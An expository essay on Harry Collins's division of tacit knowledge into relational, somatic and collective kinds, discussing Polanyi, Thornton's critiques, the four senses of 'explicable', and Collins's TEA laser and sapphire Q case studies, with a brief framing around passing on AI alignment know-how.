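# Relational, somatic and collective tacit knowledge: telling the kinds apart, and sorting the know-how of AI alignment

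## Tacit knowledge and the three kinds

Tacit knowledge is knowledge that people use without having put it into words. The usual example is cycling. Most people who can ride a bicycle cannot explain how they stay upright, and reading an explanation would not have taught them to ride. The term comes from Michael Polanyi, a physical chemist who turned to philosophy, and has since spread to the sociology of science, education and the management of firms. In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010), the sociologist Harry Collins argues that the term covers three different things. They differ in what stops anyone from writing the knowledge down, which may be the relations between people, the human body and brain, or the fact that the knowledge belongs to a community rather than to any one person.

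### Untold or untellable

Polanyi opened *The Tacit Dimension* with the claim that "we can know more than we can tell", and his first example was a face. We can pick out a person we know among a million others, but usually cannot say how. Polanyi (1962) had already discussed this example in *Tacit Knowing*, where he points out that any description we give of an acquaintance will usually fit millions of strangers. The British police of the time kept a file of 550 slides of facial features (eyes, lips, chins), from which a witness picked the closest matches, and even then the composite picture served only as one clue among others. A photograph may not be enough either. When investigators showed the atomic spy Klaus Fuchs pictures of a man called Gold, whom they suspected of being his accomplice, Fuchs hesitated. He recognized Gold only when he saw a film of him walking about.

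The word "can" makes Polanyi's claim ambiguous. Thornton (2013), in *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms*, asks whether Polanyi means that we cannot tell what we know at some particular time, or that we can never tell it. An intermediate possibility is that each element of recognizing a face could be put into words, but not all of them at once. A witness who picks a chin from the slides in the police file has conveyed something about the face that she probably could not have described unaided, so at least some of what had gone untold could be told. Whatever the file failed to capture may have been impossible to tell, or the file may only have needed to be larger.

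Polanyi's own examples include both knowledge that is merely untold and knowledge that the knower cannot tell. He reports an experiment in which psychologists briefly showed people nonsense syllables and followed certain of them with an electric shock. The subjects came to expect a shock when those syllables appeared, but when questioned they named the wrong ones. This knowledge was merely untold, since anybody could observe the right syllables once someone had pointed them out, and in a similar experiment some subjects avoided the shocks consciously. In a different experiment, people learned to silence an unpleasant noise with a muscle twitch too slight for them to feel, and Polanyi accepts that knowledge of this sort is "unspecifiable in a stronger sense". Yet the experimenters could detect the twitch by amplifying its electrical trace a million times, so someone with the right instrument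 could describe an act that the person performing it could not.

None of this troubled Polanyi, because his claim was about the knower. If a study of a swimmer's movements reveals how she keeps afloat, he meant only that she could already swim before the study and could not say how. He also explained why skills are hard to put into words. A person performing a skill relies on many particulars while attending to the whole, and attending to the particulars spoils the performance, as when a batsman looks at his bat and misses the ball.

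For anyone who wants to pass a skill on, it matters whether knowledge is untold because nobody has looked for it, because the performer cannot feel it, or because nobody knows how to state it. Soler and Zwart (2015), in *Collins's Taxonomy of Tacit Knowledge*, advise always saying for whom and when a piece of knowledge is tacit. The twitch experiment illustrates why.

### How Collins came to the term

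Collins came to tacit knowledge more or less by accident. In 1971 he was a master's student at the University of Essex, writing a dissertation on how scientists learned to build a new kind of laser. His inspiration was Thomas Kuhn's idea of a scientific paradigm, which he read as an application to science of Ludwig Wittgenstein's "forms of life", the shared ways of acting and speaking within which words have meaning. He had not then heard of Polanyi. When he submitted the work to a journal, he recalls in an interview (Fetz and Collins 2018, *Cracking the Crystal in STS*), a referee remarked that its subject was tacit knowledge. He later found out that the referee was the sociologist Michael Mulkay. Collins put the term into the title, and the paper came out as *The TEA Set* (1974).

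Collins has had mixed feelings about that ever since. In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, a reply to two reviewers of his 2010 book, he writes that the label helped people to place the paper but also tied him to a thinker whose main concern he did not share. Polanyi wanted to understand personal knowledge, meaning what goes on in an individual who recognizes something, performs a skill or makes a discovery, whereas Collins wants to know how groups hold knowledge and how it spreads. He says he has no interest in how a scientist comes to have a creative idea; he would rather know why one idea gets picked up and becomes a discovery while another does not. He thinks of knowledge as a kind of substance that people pass around. His outlook had not changed much by 2021, when he described science in Physics Today's *Q&A* as more a matter of learning a language or a culture than of transmitting separate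 bits of information.

The two interests lead to different questions about the same ability. When someone can recognize a face, Polanyi asks how their awareness of the eyes and chin contributes to seeing the whole. Collins would ask how a second person could acquire the ability, and whether anything written down would help.

Collins saw a flaw in the 1974 laser paper only decades later, while writing a book on tacit knowledge. By the time he finished the book, he had concluded that all his previous writings on the subject had "the three types confounded". In the paper, he had claimed that all knowledge, however pure, consists in part of tacit rules which may be impossible to formulate even in principle. His example was algebra. A teacher can pass on in a week the rule that a term changes its sign when it changes sides, but it makes no sense to say that he taught his pupils to use symbols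 in a particular week. Using symbols includes treating an *x* in chalk and an *x* in ballpoint as the same, while letting *x* stand for different quantities in different problems. Building up such understanding, Collins wrote, is "more like learning a language, or a skill". That comparison combines two kinds of tacit knowledge, since a language belongs to a community and a skill such as balancing belongs to one person's body. He later judged that much of what his laser builders had needed to learn was of neither kind, because there was no deep reason why somebody could not simply have told them.

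### The three kinds

A borrowed bicycle supplies an everyday example of each kind.

Relational tacit knowledge is knowledge that someone could state now but does not, because of secrecy, oversight or circumstance. The owner of the bicycle could easily say that the chain slips in the lowest gear, but she stopped using that gear years ago and does not think to mention it. Collins calls this kind of oversight a case of "mismatched saliences", in which the person who knows does not realize what the other person needs to hear.

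Somatic tacit knowledge is skill in an individual's body and brain that science could in principle describe, though the performer cannot use the description. The standard example is balancing on a bicycle, for which Polanyi gave a formula. To correct a lean, the rider must steer into a curve on the side of the lean, with a radius proportional to the square of the speed divided by the angle of imbalance (*r* ∝ *v*²/*α*). No human can ride by working this out, but Collins suggests, in a passage that Thornton quotes, that a robot with much faster reactions might.

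Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a community, and people acquire it by taking part in that community. Nobody currently knows how to make it explicit. The borrower needs it as soon as he rides into traffic. He has to judge whether a driver has seen him and intends to give way, and how much room he can fairly take at a junction. The unspoken conventions for this vary by place and period. A passage on the blog Knowledge Problem (2010) criticizes Polanyi for missing this side of cycling entirely. Collins also gives the rules of a language as an example of collective tacit knowledge.

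Collins calls relational tacit knowledge weak, somatic medium and collective strong, according to how hard each is to make explicit. The ranking does not measure how hard the knowledge is to learn, since almost any child acquires the collective knowledge in a first language, while many adults never acquire the somatic knowledge in juggling. Collins claims only that nobody can foresee how to make collective knowledge explicit by small steps from what we know today, and he allows that some genius may explain it tomorrow. The ranking also depends on what "explicit" means, and he gives that word four senses.

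Building a machine that does the task falls under one of those senses, and Thornton thinks this has an odd consequence. If a robot that rides by the formula makes human balancing less tacit, then building the robot changes the status of what a cyclist knows without changing anything about the cyclist. Thornton concludes that Collins is classifying tasks, not anyone's knowledge of how to do them. This seems a good criticism of a theory of knowledge. Collins came close to granting it when he answered a different critic. He wants to analyse knowledge as "stuff" and not as human experience, but he also holds that only humans know anything, and he admits that he has not yet found quite the right way to put the two together. The objection matters much less to someone deciding what could go into a manual or a machine, because that decision is about the task.

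### Why people confuse them

The three kinds of tacit knowledge look the same to a learner. Whether the missing piece is a secret, a knack or a custom, the written instructions are not enough, somebody else can do the thing, and the obvious course is to spend time with that person. Even relational knowledge, as Collins observes, "looks and feels just like the other kinds" until someone states it, because people get it through contact with someone who has it.

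Medical textbooks list the symptoms of each disease, but Polanyi notes that this knowledge is useless until the student has learned to apply it at the bedside. He explains all such cases in the same way, saying that a teacher's instructions always leave a gap which the pupil has to bridge by his own intelligent effort. This single explanation can hide differences that Collins's division separates. Some of what the student learns at the bedside may be a fact that the textbook's author forgot to include. Some of it will be touch, as in percussion, where the doctor taps the patient's body and interprets the feel and the sound. And some will be a sense of what the profession regards as ill enough to treat, which no single doctor decides.

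The example also shows the other source of confusion, which is that the kinds mostly occur together. Charles Lowney, one of the two reviewers Collins was answering, had offered the skill of a master craftsman as an instance of relational tacit knowledge. Collins was taken aback and replied that no craft is an instance of just one kind. A machine can do much of a master baker's work, he pointed out, but it cannot judge how far a finished loaf may fall short and still be acceptable. The same goes for fighting arts. A fighter's speed may be largely somatic, but the criteria for a right move are collective, so smashing the opponent's head with a baseball bat would be a way to win but not a right move. The question of which kind of tacit knowledge is involved therefore has to be asked about a particular piece of know-how within a trade, not about baking or medicine as a whole.

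### What depends on the kind

The same question arises in AI alignment, the work of making artificial intelligence systems act as people intend. Much of this work concerns language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text to produce text of their own. One common way to train them is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and mark the better ones, and developers then adjust the model to produce more answers like those. Developers usually do this with a reward model, a second model trained on the human comparisons to score any new answer by estimating how much people would like it. A developer can also write a constitution, a document that sets out in ordinary language the principles a model should follow, and use it in training, for instance by having a model grade answers against those principles. People can compare answers without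 explaining their preferences, whereas a constitution contains only what somebody managed to write.

As in any trade, people who work on AI alignment have know-how that newcomers lack, and what will help newcomers depends on which kind it is. If it is relational, better documentation is enough, provided someone asks the right question and writes down the answer. If it is somatic, documentation will fall short, and newcomers need either practice or a machine that does the job in its own way. If it is collective, newcomers have to join the community and stay for a good while. Edgar Whitley of the London School of Economics, commenting on Collins's book, wrote that a firm hoping to make money from another firm's ideas needs long-term access to that firm's people as well as its plans and formulas.

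A group that believes something can't be explained, when it has only neglected to write it down, will put newcomers through a year's apprenticeship to learn what one page could have taught them. If the group instead treats a custom as something it forgot to write down, it will keep adding to a manual, and newcomers who follow the manual exactly will still get things wrong.

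## Deciding what counts as writing knowledge down

Whether one page could replace a year's apprenticeship depends partly on what can be conveyed on a page, and Collins spends the first half of his 2010 book on that question. He defines tacit knowledge as knowledge that nobody has made explicit, so his definition is only as clear as the word "explicit". In the reply to his reviewers, Collins recalls telling people when he started that the first draft would take about four weeks. The work took two years, and it started to become clear only after he noticed that nobody seemed to have worked out what explicit knowledge is. He could find no book titled "explicit knowledge" and no encyclopedia entry on it.

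### Strings and their readers

Collins starts from what he calls a string, which is any physical thing with a pattern. Print, photographs, the vibrations in the air when someone speaks, and the marks waves leave on a beach are all strings. A string has no meaning of its own, only the meaning people give it when they interpret it. He avoided the word "symbol" because a symbol already means something, so using symbols to explain how people make knowledge explicit would assume part of the answer. He compares that mistake to knocking down a coconut with a stone, naming all such stones "knocker downers", and then needing a whole philosophy to explain why they sometimes knock nothing down.

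One pedantic result of Collins's way of speaking is that, strictly, there is no such thing as a French-language cookbook, only a book that some French speakers can interpret as instructions for cooking coq au vin. But the pedantry is useful to anyone who writes manuals, because it directs their attention to the reader.

Collins's best example is a beer mat from about 1985. It advertised the drink Babycham in British pubs, and a few lines on the back explained how a hologram works: someone photographs an object in laser light, split so that it goes all around the object, and the result is a three-dimensional picture. Collins asks what a drinker could do after reading this that he could not do before. He could not make a hologram or repair one. He might be able to answer a quiz question about whether holography uses lasers, but only if he read English and already had some idea of what a laser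 is. A technical paper on holography would contain far more, and a physicist might learn from it how to make a hologram. The drinker would get nothing from the extra pages because he does not know the language the physicist reads them in.

Collins says that communication takes place only if a string makes the recipient do something or leaves the recipient able to do something new. By this standard, much schooling does not count as communication. As a boy he learned to chant the multiplication table, and he can still work out seven times eight that way, but he says the chanting taught him no more arithmetic than having the table written on his forehead would have.

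When a communication fails, people can change either the string or the recipient. They can magnify a message that is too small to read or add to one that is too short to follow. For example, a teacher who has asked a child to multiply 2.54 by ten can add that the decimal point moves one place to the right. If that does not work, the recipient has to change. Someone who cannot lift a heavy weight after reading how to do it may succeed with the same instructions after six months of building muscle. Collins distinguishes this kind of physical training from becoming fluent in a language. Muscles, once built, will serve for the same lift indefinitely, but a language keeps changing with the society that speaks it, so a person who had learned only a fixed set of responses would soon sound wooden and then archaic. The only known way to become fluent is to spend time among the speakers.

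### Four senses of "explicable"

Collins distinguishes four things people may mean when they call knowledge explicable. Suppose a novice follows a recipe's instruction to "cook the custard gently until it coats the back of a spoon" and produces scrambled eggs.

**Elaboration** means using a longer string where a short one has failed. The author of the recipe could add that the cook should dip a wooden spoon in the custard, draw a finger across the back, and take the pan off the heat if the line stays clear. Collins illustrates this sense with an old joke about a pub where the regulars know each other's funny stories so well that they call out a number and everybody laughs. A stranger hears only numbers, but he could get any of the jokes if someone told it to him in full, provided he had a sense of humour. Collins argues that although longer strings sometimes work, it does not follow that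 a long enough one could convey anything.

**Transformation** means changing the physical form of a string without adding anything to it. If the novice could not read the recipe because the print was too small, someone could enlarge it; if it was on a disc, a computer could put it on a screen. Transforming a string doesn't require understanding it, so a clerk with a table of equivalents can turn letters into Morse code and back without knowing what the message means. Putting the recipe into French is what Collins calls translation, because it depends on the meaning and so always risks losing some of it. The safeguards differ too. Engineers who fear that noise will garble a signal send it several times, but a cook who fears that a pupil has misunderstood will explain again in other words.

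**Mechanization** means building a machine that does the job. A manufacturer could sell an electric pan that stirs the custard and switches itself off at the right temperature. The novice would then have custard but be no closer to knowing how to make it. Mechanization also doesn't require anyone to put the skill into words. Collins describes a robot arm for painting chairs that a skilled worker first guides through the job by hand. The machine records the movements on magnetic tape and then repeats them, and probably no one ever examines the tape.

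A machine may also do less of a task than it seems to. Collins is 69 inches tall, and a pocket calculator converts this to 175.26 centimetres. He points out that his height varies by more than a quarter of a centimetre depending on how he brushes his hair, so the last two digits are absurd. The calculator does the multiplication, but the user has to know how much precision makes sense for a person's height.

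**Explanation** means giving a scientific account of what happens. When heated, egg proteins unfold and link into a mesh that thickens the milk, but too much heat makes them clump. Knowing this would help the novice pass a food chemistry exam and help an engineer design the pan, but it might not help the novice make custard. Collins illustrates the point with two newspaper accounts of kicking a goal in rugby. In one, Jonathan Webb, then England's full-back, described how he angled the ball, took four precise steps back and pictured the kick sailing over. In the other, the kicker placed an "ellipsoid of revolution" on a rectangular hyperbola and sent it along a parabola. A player who already had strong enough legs and much of the skill might learn something from Webb, but only a student of ballistics, or perhaps someone building a kicking machine, could use the geometry.

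A piece of knowledge can therefore be explicit in one sense and not in another. Collins admits that he has no theory explaining why there are four senses rather than three or five, and says he put the list together "with a lot of sweat and a pick and shovel". The list is probably best used as a checklist, mainly to stop people from switching between senses without noticing. For instance, someone might argue that because scientists have explained a skill, a trainee should be able to learn it from the explanation.

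People also write down hints that help others learn a skill but don't state the skill itself. Golfers hum the "Blue Danube" to get the rhythm of the swing. It helps people learning to cycle to hear that balance usually takes between half an hour and half a day, because they then know not to give up after ten minutes. One scientist told Collins that getting a helium-neon laser to work takes so much patience that nobody would believe it possible without being told, and added, "Once you know it will go you can do it." Collins accepts calling such hints explicit knowledge in ordinary talk, since people can print them and carry them about. But none of them is a version of the skill itself, so even a large collection of good advice is no evidence that the skill has been written down.

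### What "cannot" means

Collins thinks the whole literature is ambiguous between knowledge that has not been told and knowledge that cannot be told. He also distinguishes eight meanings of "cannot", according to *A Clinical Perspective on Tacit Knowledge and Its Varieties*, a review of his book by the physician Stephen Henry. Some of the differences matter a great deal to anyone deciding whether to keep trying to write something down.

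Sometimes people can state any single item of what they know, but not all of it at once. The members of a laboratory could write down any one thing they have left unsaid, but they don't have time to write down everything. They also don't know in advance which items a newcomer will lack, so they need the newcomer to ask a good question.

In other cases a description is possible in principle but far too laborious in practice. Collins imagines a machine that records the composition and position of every atom on the surface of the *Mona Lisa*, and a second machine that uses the record to paint a copy indistinguishable from the original to the naked eye. He sees no philosophical obstacle to this, though it would take an enormous amount of work.

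A statement may also exist in a form that people cannot use. Shakespeare's works in binary code contain the same information as the printed plays, but they have too many digits for a human reader to cope with. Polanyi's bicycle formula is another example. These limits affect machines much less.

Collins reserves the strongest "cannot" for collective knowledge, but even that describes only what science can foresee today. He compares the social to gravity in Newton's physics, which had plain effects although nobody could see it, touch it or explain how it worked. He expects that, for the foreseeable future, the only actions that are not "explicable" in any of the four senses will be those that a person can perform correctly only by understanding the social context. This is a prediction about what people will manage to build and explain, and a machine that performed such actions correctly could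 prove it wrong.

### The rules regress

Collins also makes a more general argument, taken from Wittgenstein, that no text can be complete because rules can never contain all the rules for their own application. Take the rule that one should not walk too close to others in the street. To follow it, a person has to know how close is too close, which varies with the circumstances. A further rule could list the circumstances, but then the person would need another rule for recognizing which of them he was in, and so on without end.

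His other example is a number series, which he used in *Changing Order* (1985) and which Thornton examines in *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms*. Asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8 in the same way, nearly everyone says 10, 12, 14, 16. "Go on in the same way" does not settle this, because someone could call many different continuations the same. According to Collins, the more exact rule "add a 2 each time" does not settle it either, since a person could obey it by writing a 2 after the last figure, which gives 82, 822, 8222. At a sports ground the correct continuation might be "who do we appreciate?" Yet people know which continuation is wanted. Collins concludes that there is more to a rule than anyone can specify, and that a shared form of life, which he later calls tacit knowledge, supplies the rest.

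Thornton replies that Wittgenstein drew a different lesson. Collins pictures a teacher who understands more than he manages to say and a pupil who has to guess the rest. Wittgenstein considered that picture and rejected it: "Every explanation which I can give myself I give to him too." He also considered the objection that the opening numbers were open to several interpretations, so the pupil must have chosen one. He answered that a doubt was possible in certain circumstances, but that this does not mean anybody had one. On this reading, a pupil who hears "add two" and writes 10 has understood what the teacher said and did not have to guess the rest.

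Thornton speculates that the regress led Collins to strings. If no words can fully express a meaning, it is natural to treat words as mere marks and to put all the meaning in the interpreter. Collins then has to explain why a given mark is easier to interpret one way than another. He says the mark "affords" one interpretation more readily, but admits that this is a lazy term that hides gaps in his understanding. Thornton thinks Collins created this difficulty himself. Among people who have the custom of using signposts, a signpost can simply mean "turn left", and regular drivers have no doubt about what a stop sign means.

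Thornton agrees with Collins that no mark has a meaning apart from a practice of using it, and Collins agrees that people brought up in the practice nearly always go on correctly. They disagree about whether the practice is something further that the teacher knew and failed to say. I think Thornton is right that it need not be, since ordinary teaching would otherwise be hard to understand. In any case, the regress helps little in sorting know-how. If it shows that one text leaves something out, it shows the same of every text, including the multiplication table, so it cannot pick out the knowledge that belongs to a community. That requires checking whether particular learners go wrong when given the best available instructions.

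### Thornton's typist

Thornton objects that Collins classifies tasks, not anyone's knowledge of them. The objection is easiest to test on typing, an example from Collins's own book. A skilled typist knows where the keys are without thinking, a beginner has to look for each letter, and a machine could scan a printed page and retype it without knowing anything. Thornton suggests that an account of tacit knowledge should tell these cases apart. One might say that the skilled typist has tacit knowledge, the beginner has explicit knowledge, and the machine has none.

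Collins sets these differences aside. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus thought it important that skilled typists slow down if they try to follow the rules they first learned, but Collins says this shows only how humans work. A machine could monitor every key and still type as fast as any person. The constraints on human typists, he writes, have "nothing to do with knowledge as knowledge". Because mechanization is one of his four senses, the existence of the machine also makes typing less tacit.

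Thornton finds it hard to see how that could be a fact about the typist. A woman may have typed for thirty years when an engineer in another town gets a machine to type. She has not heard of the machine, her fingers move as they did the day before, and she can say no more than before about how she finds the keys. If her knowledge has become less tacit, the change came about through what Thornton calls "action at a distance".

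Thornton again traces the problem to strings. Patterns are everywhere in nature, and Collins holds that transforming a string is continuous with ordinary cause and effect. But if every cause and effect is a transformation of strings, and transformation is a way of making things explicit, nothing seems to be left that could count as tacit knowledge. Collins partly answered this in his response to his reviewer Charles Lowney, who had pointed out that building a machine was just one more transformation. Collins wrote that nobody would build a machine unless they could use and interpret it, and that this is why building one makes something explicit. This answer handles the marks on the beach, which make nothing explicit unless someone interprets them, but not the typist, because people do use the engineer's machine.

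Collins's broader defence is that human experience is the wrong place to start, because what we find easy or hard depends on the bodies we happen to have. He would first look at everything that might count as knowledge, and only then ask how humans manage to use it. He is also impatient with people who ask whether something tacit can be knowledge at all. Someone who can ride a bicycle knows how to ride it, whether or not he knows how he does it, and Collins thinks philosophers find this puzzling only because they begin with a definition of knowing that suits explicit knowledge. He denies that machines know anything because they do not share our social and intentional life, but this does not remove the difficulty he admits in treating knowledge as "stuff".

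Thornton is right that the engineer did not change the typist's knowledge or make it any less tacit. He made it possible for her employer to get letters typed without her. An apprentice who wants to learn to type is no better off than before. Collins's classification still holds as an account of the obstacles to passing on an ability or getting the work done by other means. Henry makes a similar distinction. He found the three kinds helpful for sorting the comments that doctors and patients had made about recordings of their consultations, but he holds that whether knowledge is tacit depends on how it functions for the people who rely on it. He also holds that Collins's question matters much less to someone who wants to understand how a doctor and a patient reach a decision.

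Most of this confusion disappears under Soler and Zwart's rule of saying for whom and when. They object to how Collins defines relational knowledge but accept his four senses, and in *Collins's Taxonomy of Tacit Knowledge* they add that anyone who calls knowledge explicit or explicable should say which of the four they mean. The typist's knowledge of the keys is tacit for her while she types at speed. The layout of the keyboard is explicit by elaboration for a beginner with a chart. Typing is explicit by mechanization for the employer from the day the machine arrives. All three can be true at once, and none implies that the typist has changed.

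### The order of tests

To find out which kind of tacit knowledge a piece of know-how is, one can ask the following, in this order.

1. What exactly is the knowledge, who has it, and who is supposed to learn it? "How to make custard" is too broad, because it will contain knowledge of several kinds.
2. Could someone state it now, in words that this learner could use? If so, it is relational.
3. If not, do only human limits, such as slow reactions or dull senses, stop the learner from using a statement that science could in principle provide? If so, it is somatic.
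4. Does correct performance depend on the standards of a community, which change and which a learner picks up by taking part? If so, it is collective.

Suppose a grandmother makes good custard and her grandson does not. She takes the pan off the heat a little early because the custard keeps thickening in the hot pan. She has never thought to mention this, but she could explain it in one sentence, so this knowledge is relational. She also feels through the spoon when the custard begins to drag. This knowledge is somatic, because an instrument could measure the resistance, but her grandson would not learn to feel it by reading the measurements. Knowing how thick to make the custard is collective, because the right thickness depends on who will be eating it and what they are used to. A cook who had memorized the right thickness for 1960 might disappoint people today.

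The question of whether the knowledge can be stated comes early because it is usually the easiest to answer, and because the other kinds are hard to see until someone has identified what could be said but hasn't been. Collins reports that he could not separate somatic from collective knowledge until he had set aside the relational kind. The inquiry should continue even when the answer is yes. Once the grandmother has mentioned the hot pan, anything her grandson still gets wrong involves another piece of know-how, and the same questions apply to it.

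Some know-how will fail the test for each kind. Nobody can state it, nobody has reason to think that the learner's body is all that would stop him from using a scientific description of it, and it doesn't seem to depend on a community's standards. It would be a mistake to call such knowledge collective just because it fails the other tests. Perhaps nobody has studied it properly yet, and it should stay unsorted until someone does.

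## Recognizing relational tacit knowledge: what people leave unsaid

Somebody could state relational knowledge now, so the question is why nobody has. Collins (2001), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, drew up an early list of reasons to explain why scientists who cannot repeat an experiment from a published paper often succeed after visiting the laboratory that did it first. The list included concealed knowledge, mismatched saliences, ostensive knowledge (which people convey by pointing) and unrecognized knowledge, and all four reappear in his 2010 book as forms of relational knowledge. It also included abilities such as speaking grammatically without knowing how one does it, but he does not count these as relational in the book.

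The book adds logistically demanding knowledge, which would take too much work to set out. In 2001 Collins had treated a journal's lack of space as a kind of concealment. Separating such knowledge from concealment makes sense because a person with a secret needs a reason to talk, whereas a person with too much to say needs time or help.

### Why things go unsaid

Suppose a school caretaker retires after thirty years and leaves his successor a manual for the old boiler. The manual may be incomplete for any of Collins's reasons, and the same reasons could leave gaps in instructions for building a laser or training a language model.

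He may be keeping a secret. If he hopes the school will hire him back by the day, he has a motive for not mentioning his trick for restarting the pump. People with secrets seldom refuse to talk and more often answer each question truthfully but volunteer nothing, so an expert who never says more than he was asked may be concealing something. The school has to give him a reason to talk, perhaps by paying him for the handover, or find somebody with less to protect, because asking him for a better manual won't help.

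Other things are easy to show and hard to describe. A caretaker could write a page about the noise a pump makes when it has air in it without enabling his successor to pick it out. If he points to the pump while it is making the noise, she will recognize it from then on. People reveal this ostensive knowledge by saying "like that" and reaching for the object, and they can pass it on by bringing the learner to the object or sending her a sample. It counts as relational knowledge only if pointing is a way of stating something, which seems reasonable as long as one or two demonstrations are enough. A learner who needs weeks of practice after the demonstration is probably acquiring a somatic skill.

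The school also has two hundred radiators, many of them with valves that stick. The caretaker can immediately answer a question about any one of them, but he has never had a free week to list them all. Knowledge is probably logistically demanding if someone can answer each particular question quickly but is dismayed when asked for everything. Someone can follow the caretaker round and take notes, or his successor can write down each fact when she first needs it. Commoncog, a blog that summarizes part of the 2010 book, warns that making relational knowledge explicit can take a lot of effort. Researchers who study how experts make decisions at work often need weeks or months to put one expert's knowledge into words.

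The main valve closes anticlockwise. The caretaker stopped noticing long ago that this is odd, and his successor has no reason to ask. When she finds out, he will say he assumed she knew. Collins's remedy for such mismatched saliences is for the two to watch each other work, since the caretaker will think of the valve as soon as he sees her turn it the wrong way. Commoncog adds that some people leave things unsaid because they are bad at teaching. This probably doesn't need its own category, because an observant learner can notice much of what a poor teacher misses.

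Finally, the caretaker always props open the boiler-room door so that he can hear the school bell. He does not know that the boiler needs the air, so the door won't be in the manual, and he wouldn't mention it even if he answered every question about the boiler honestly. People can detect unrecognized knowledge when a learner follows instructions that everybody thinks complete and still fails, or when the expert fails after changing something he thought trivial. The best remedy is to copy everything that works, including habits that look pointless, and then change one thing at a time. A successor who had trained beside the caretaker might have propped the door open too. Collins describes this happening in laboratories, where a visitor picks up a habit from the host and neither realizes that it matters.

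### The TEA laser

In the late 1960s many laboratories were trying to get more power out of gas lasers by raising the gas pressure. These lasers need an evenly spread electric discharge, but at higher pressures the current tends to jump through the gas in an arc, like a small lightning bolt. The solution was to send the current across the laser instead of along it, which kept the voltage manageable, and in pulses too short for an arc to build up. The result was the "transversely excited atmospheric pressure", or TEA, laser.

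A Canadian defence laboratory, which Collins calls Origin, had the laser running early in 1968 but could not announce it for two years because the work was secret. A journal referee then rejected the first article as not particularly interesting. Most British scientists heard of the laser from a short note in *New Scientist* in January 1970 about a version in a plywood box, and a journal article followed in June. The equipment cost between £500 and £2,000, and anyone who had built the simpler model once could build another in a few days.

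By the summer of 1971 Collins had found seven British laboratories that had built the laser or were building it. He interviewed their members, and later visited the five North American laboratories from which the technique had come to Britain. Nobody he spoke to had got a laser working from written sources alone, even with preprints and internal reports, though several had tried. The successful builders had all visited, telephoned or exchanged staff with a laboratory that had a working laser, and they often had to go back after a first failure. Collins also heard of two failed attempts to learn from somebody who "had all the particulars" but had never built the laser himself.

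This is good evidence that the papers were inadequate, but much weaker evidence that no paper could have been adequate. Collins admits that someone might reinvent the laser without reading anything, and that a new experimental field was unusually well suited to making his point.

Some of what the papers lacked was secret. A member of Origin said that what people publish is "never enough to enable anyone else to do it". Nearly every laboratory told Collins at first that visitors could look around whenever they liked. Only detailed technical questions revealed that some hosts answered visitors' questions but volunteered nothing more. One scientist said he had always told the truth, "but not the whole truth". The university laboratories feared that larger rivals would take their ideas and get ahead. Grimbledon, a government laboratory, was the most open because it was so far ahead of the universities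 that it had little to lose. Collins at first wondered whether the universities didn't know about one another, but none of them got in touch with the others after he told them who else was building the laser.

Other omissions had nothing to do with secrecy. One version of the laser needed electrodes with a special curved shape. The laboratory that had developed it passed on the equations for the curve and gave the impression that the machining had to be very precise. A laboratory that took this seriously could not make the electrodes. Another British laboratory filed them roughly to shape from templates, and an American one used lengths of aluminium banister rail. Both versions worked perfectly. The builders already had an exact description of the electrodes, but they needed to be told that they could ignore most of it. Somebody later published a very full account of the laser, with scale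 drawings and manufacturers' part numbers. An American group that set out to follow it first telephoned its authors to check that they really meant the tolerances, and changed the electrode material after the call.

In some cases no one could have supplied the missing detail, because no one knew that it mattered. A scientist at Origin could see from experience that another laboratory's laser worked because of the inductance of its transformer (the tendency of a coil or wire to resist rapid changes in current), which people then thought insignificant. One British group built what seemed an exact copy of a working laser, could not get it to work or explain why it failed, and gave up. Thornton's *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* recounts another of Collins's cases, in which a scientist with a working laser had surprising difficulty building a second one like it.

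Thornton also quotes Collins on the laser's top lead, the wire that carries current to the upper electrode. The longer this wire is, the greater its inductance and the harder it is to get a very short pulse through it. Early builders did not necessarily know this, but they copied designs that happened to have short top leads, so their own lasers had them too.

### The Q of sapphire

The quality factor, or Q, of a struck bell measures how slowly its ringing dies away. If an object vibrates *f* times a second, the size of its vibration halves in about 0.22 × *Q*/*f* seconds. From about 1980, a team led by Vladimir Braginsky at Moscow State University reported Qs of up to 4 × 10⁸ for sapphire at room temperature. The crystals were small and vibrated about 40,000 times a second, so at that Q the vibration would take about 37 minutes to halve. (Collins writes of tens of years, apparently because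 he took Q for a number of seconds.) Physicists designing detectors for gravitational waves, which are faint ripples in space and time, were interested because mirrors made of such a material would add less noise to the signal.

Groups at Caltech, Stanford, Perth and Glasgow tried to repeat the measurement. Until the summer of 1999 nobody outside Moscow got above about 5 × 10⁷, an eighth of the highest Russian figure.

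The experimenter hangs a sapphire cylinder in a loop of thread inside a vacuum chamber, sets it ringing with an alternating electric field, switches the field off, and uses a laser to track how the vibration dies away. Anything that touches the crystal can drain energy from it. The thread may rub against the crystal, slip in its clamp, or vibrate at the crystal's own frequency, and the remaining air takes some energy too. These losses all make the measured Q too low, and very few faults could make it too high. A Western group that measured a low Q therefore had reason to suspect its own technique. But it could also suspect that the Russians had special crystals, and the Russians did nothing to discourage the idea that they had developed some for the military.

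In more disputed experiments, people can judge who did the experiment properly only by who got the right result, which is what they disagree about. Collins named this the experimenters' regress. Pinch (2013), in *Tacit knowledge and realism and constructivism in the writings of Harry Collins*, questions what Collins concludes from some of his examples. He also sees a tension between the regress and the idea of tacit knowledge, which seems to assume that one laboratory can have a real skill that another lacks. That assumption looks fairly safe for sapphire, because it is hard to accidentally make a crystal ring for longer than it should.

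In the summer of 1998 members of the Glasgow group spent a week in Moscow, and soon afterwards a Russian scientist, whom Collins calls Checkhov, spent a week in Glasgow. They did not achieve a high Q in either place, but the visits convinced the Glasgow scientists that the Russian results were genuine, because they had seen how carefully the Russians worked. Checkhov left them a piece of sapphire, and they tried 20 different suspensions on it over three weeks without getting a Q above about 2 × 10⁷. When they wrote to him, he looked in the Moscow notebooks and found that the piece was not as good as he had said, but they still did not doubt him.

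He came back in the summer of 1999 with another piece. The group spent 90 hours in the laboratory over the week, and in mid-June they measured a Q above 10⁸, the first such measurement in the West. They then got a similar figure from American-grown sapphire, so the result did not depend on Russian crystals. Later a member of the group repeated the measurement at Stanford with no Russian present.

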